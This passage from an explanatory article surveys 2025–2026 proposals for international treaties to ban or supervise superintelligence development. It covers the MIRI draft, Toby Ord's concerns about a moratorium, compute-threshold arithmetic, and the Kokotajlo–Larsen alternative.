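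Scher and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical path to such a treaty, which they do not present as a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with voluntary transparency, then notify each other of major training runs above agreed thresholds, and later negotiate the ban. This shows that at least some supporters of a ban see reporting duties as a step towards it, but it is not evidence that the governments that adopted reporting duties had the same plan.

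### Responses and later versions

Other proposals would use a treaty to slow or supervise large training runs without banning them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty plans, recommends a compute threshold that triggers rigorous oversight. A developer whose model passed its audits could continue above the threshold.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity has established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to build superintelligence, but he also sees risks in a moratorium. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a moratorium could provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when it lifts. The MIRI draft partly addresses these risks by letting the council limit chip production. It would also keep the ban until alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue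 the goals people intend, had a record of success over several years. But many developers could still gather just below a cap that costs a million dollars to reach.

MIRI has kept to its position in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in conference proceedings. They still judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 operations in July was equivalent to one of about 2 × 10^24 when the first version appeared eight months earlier. If it grows sixfold a year, the equivalent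 is 3.3 × 10^24.

The same month, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed a slower path to superintelligence, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Kokotajlo and Larsen had both commented on earlier versions of the MIRI draft. The six also want to delay superintelligence, perhaps by a decade or so, and to make AI companies be more transparent. But they would spread power across more companies and countries, which is nearly the opposite of giving one consortium the sole right to train.
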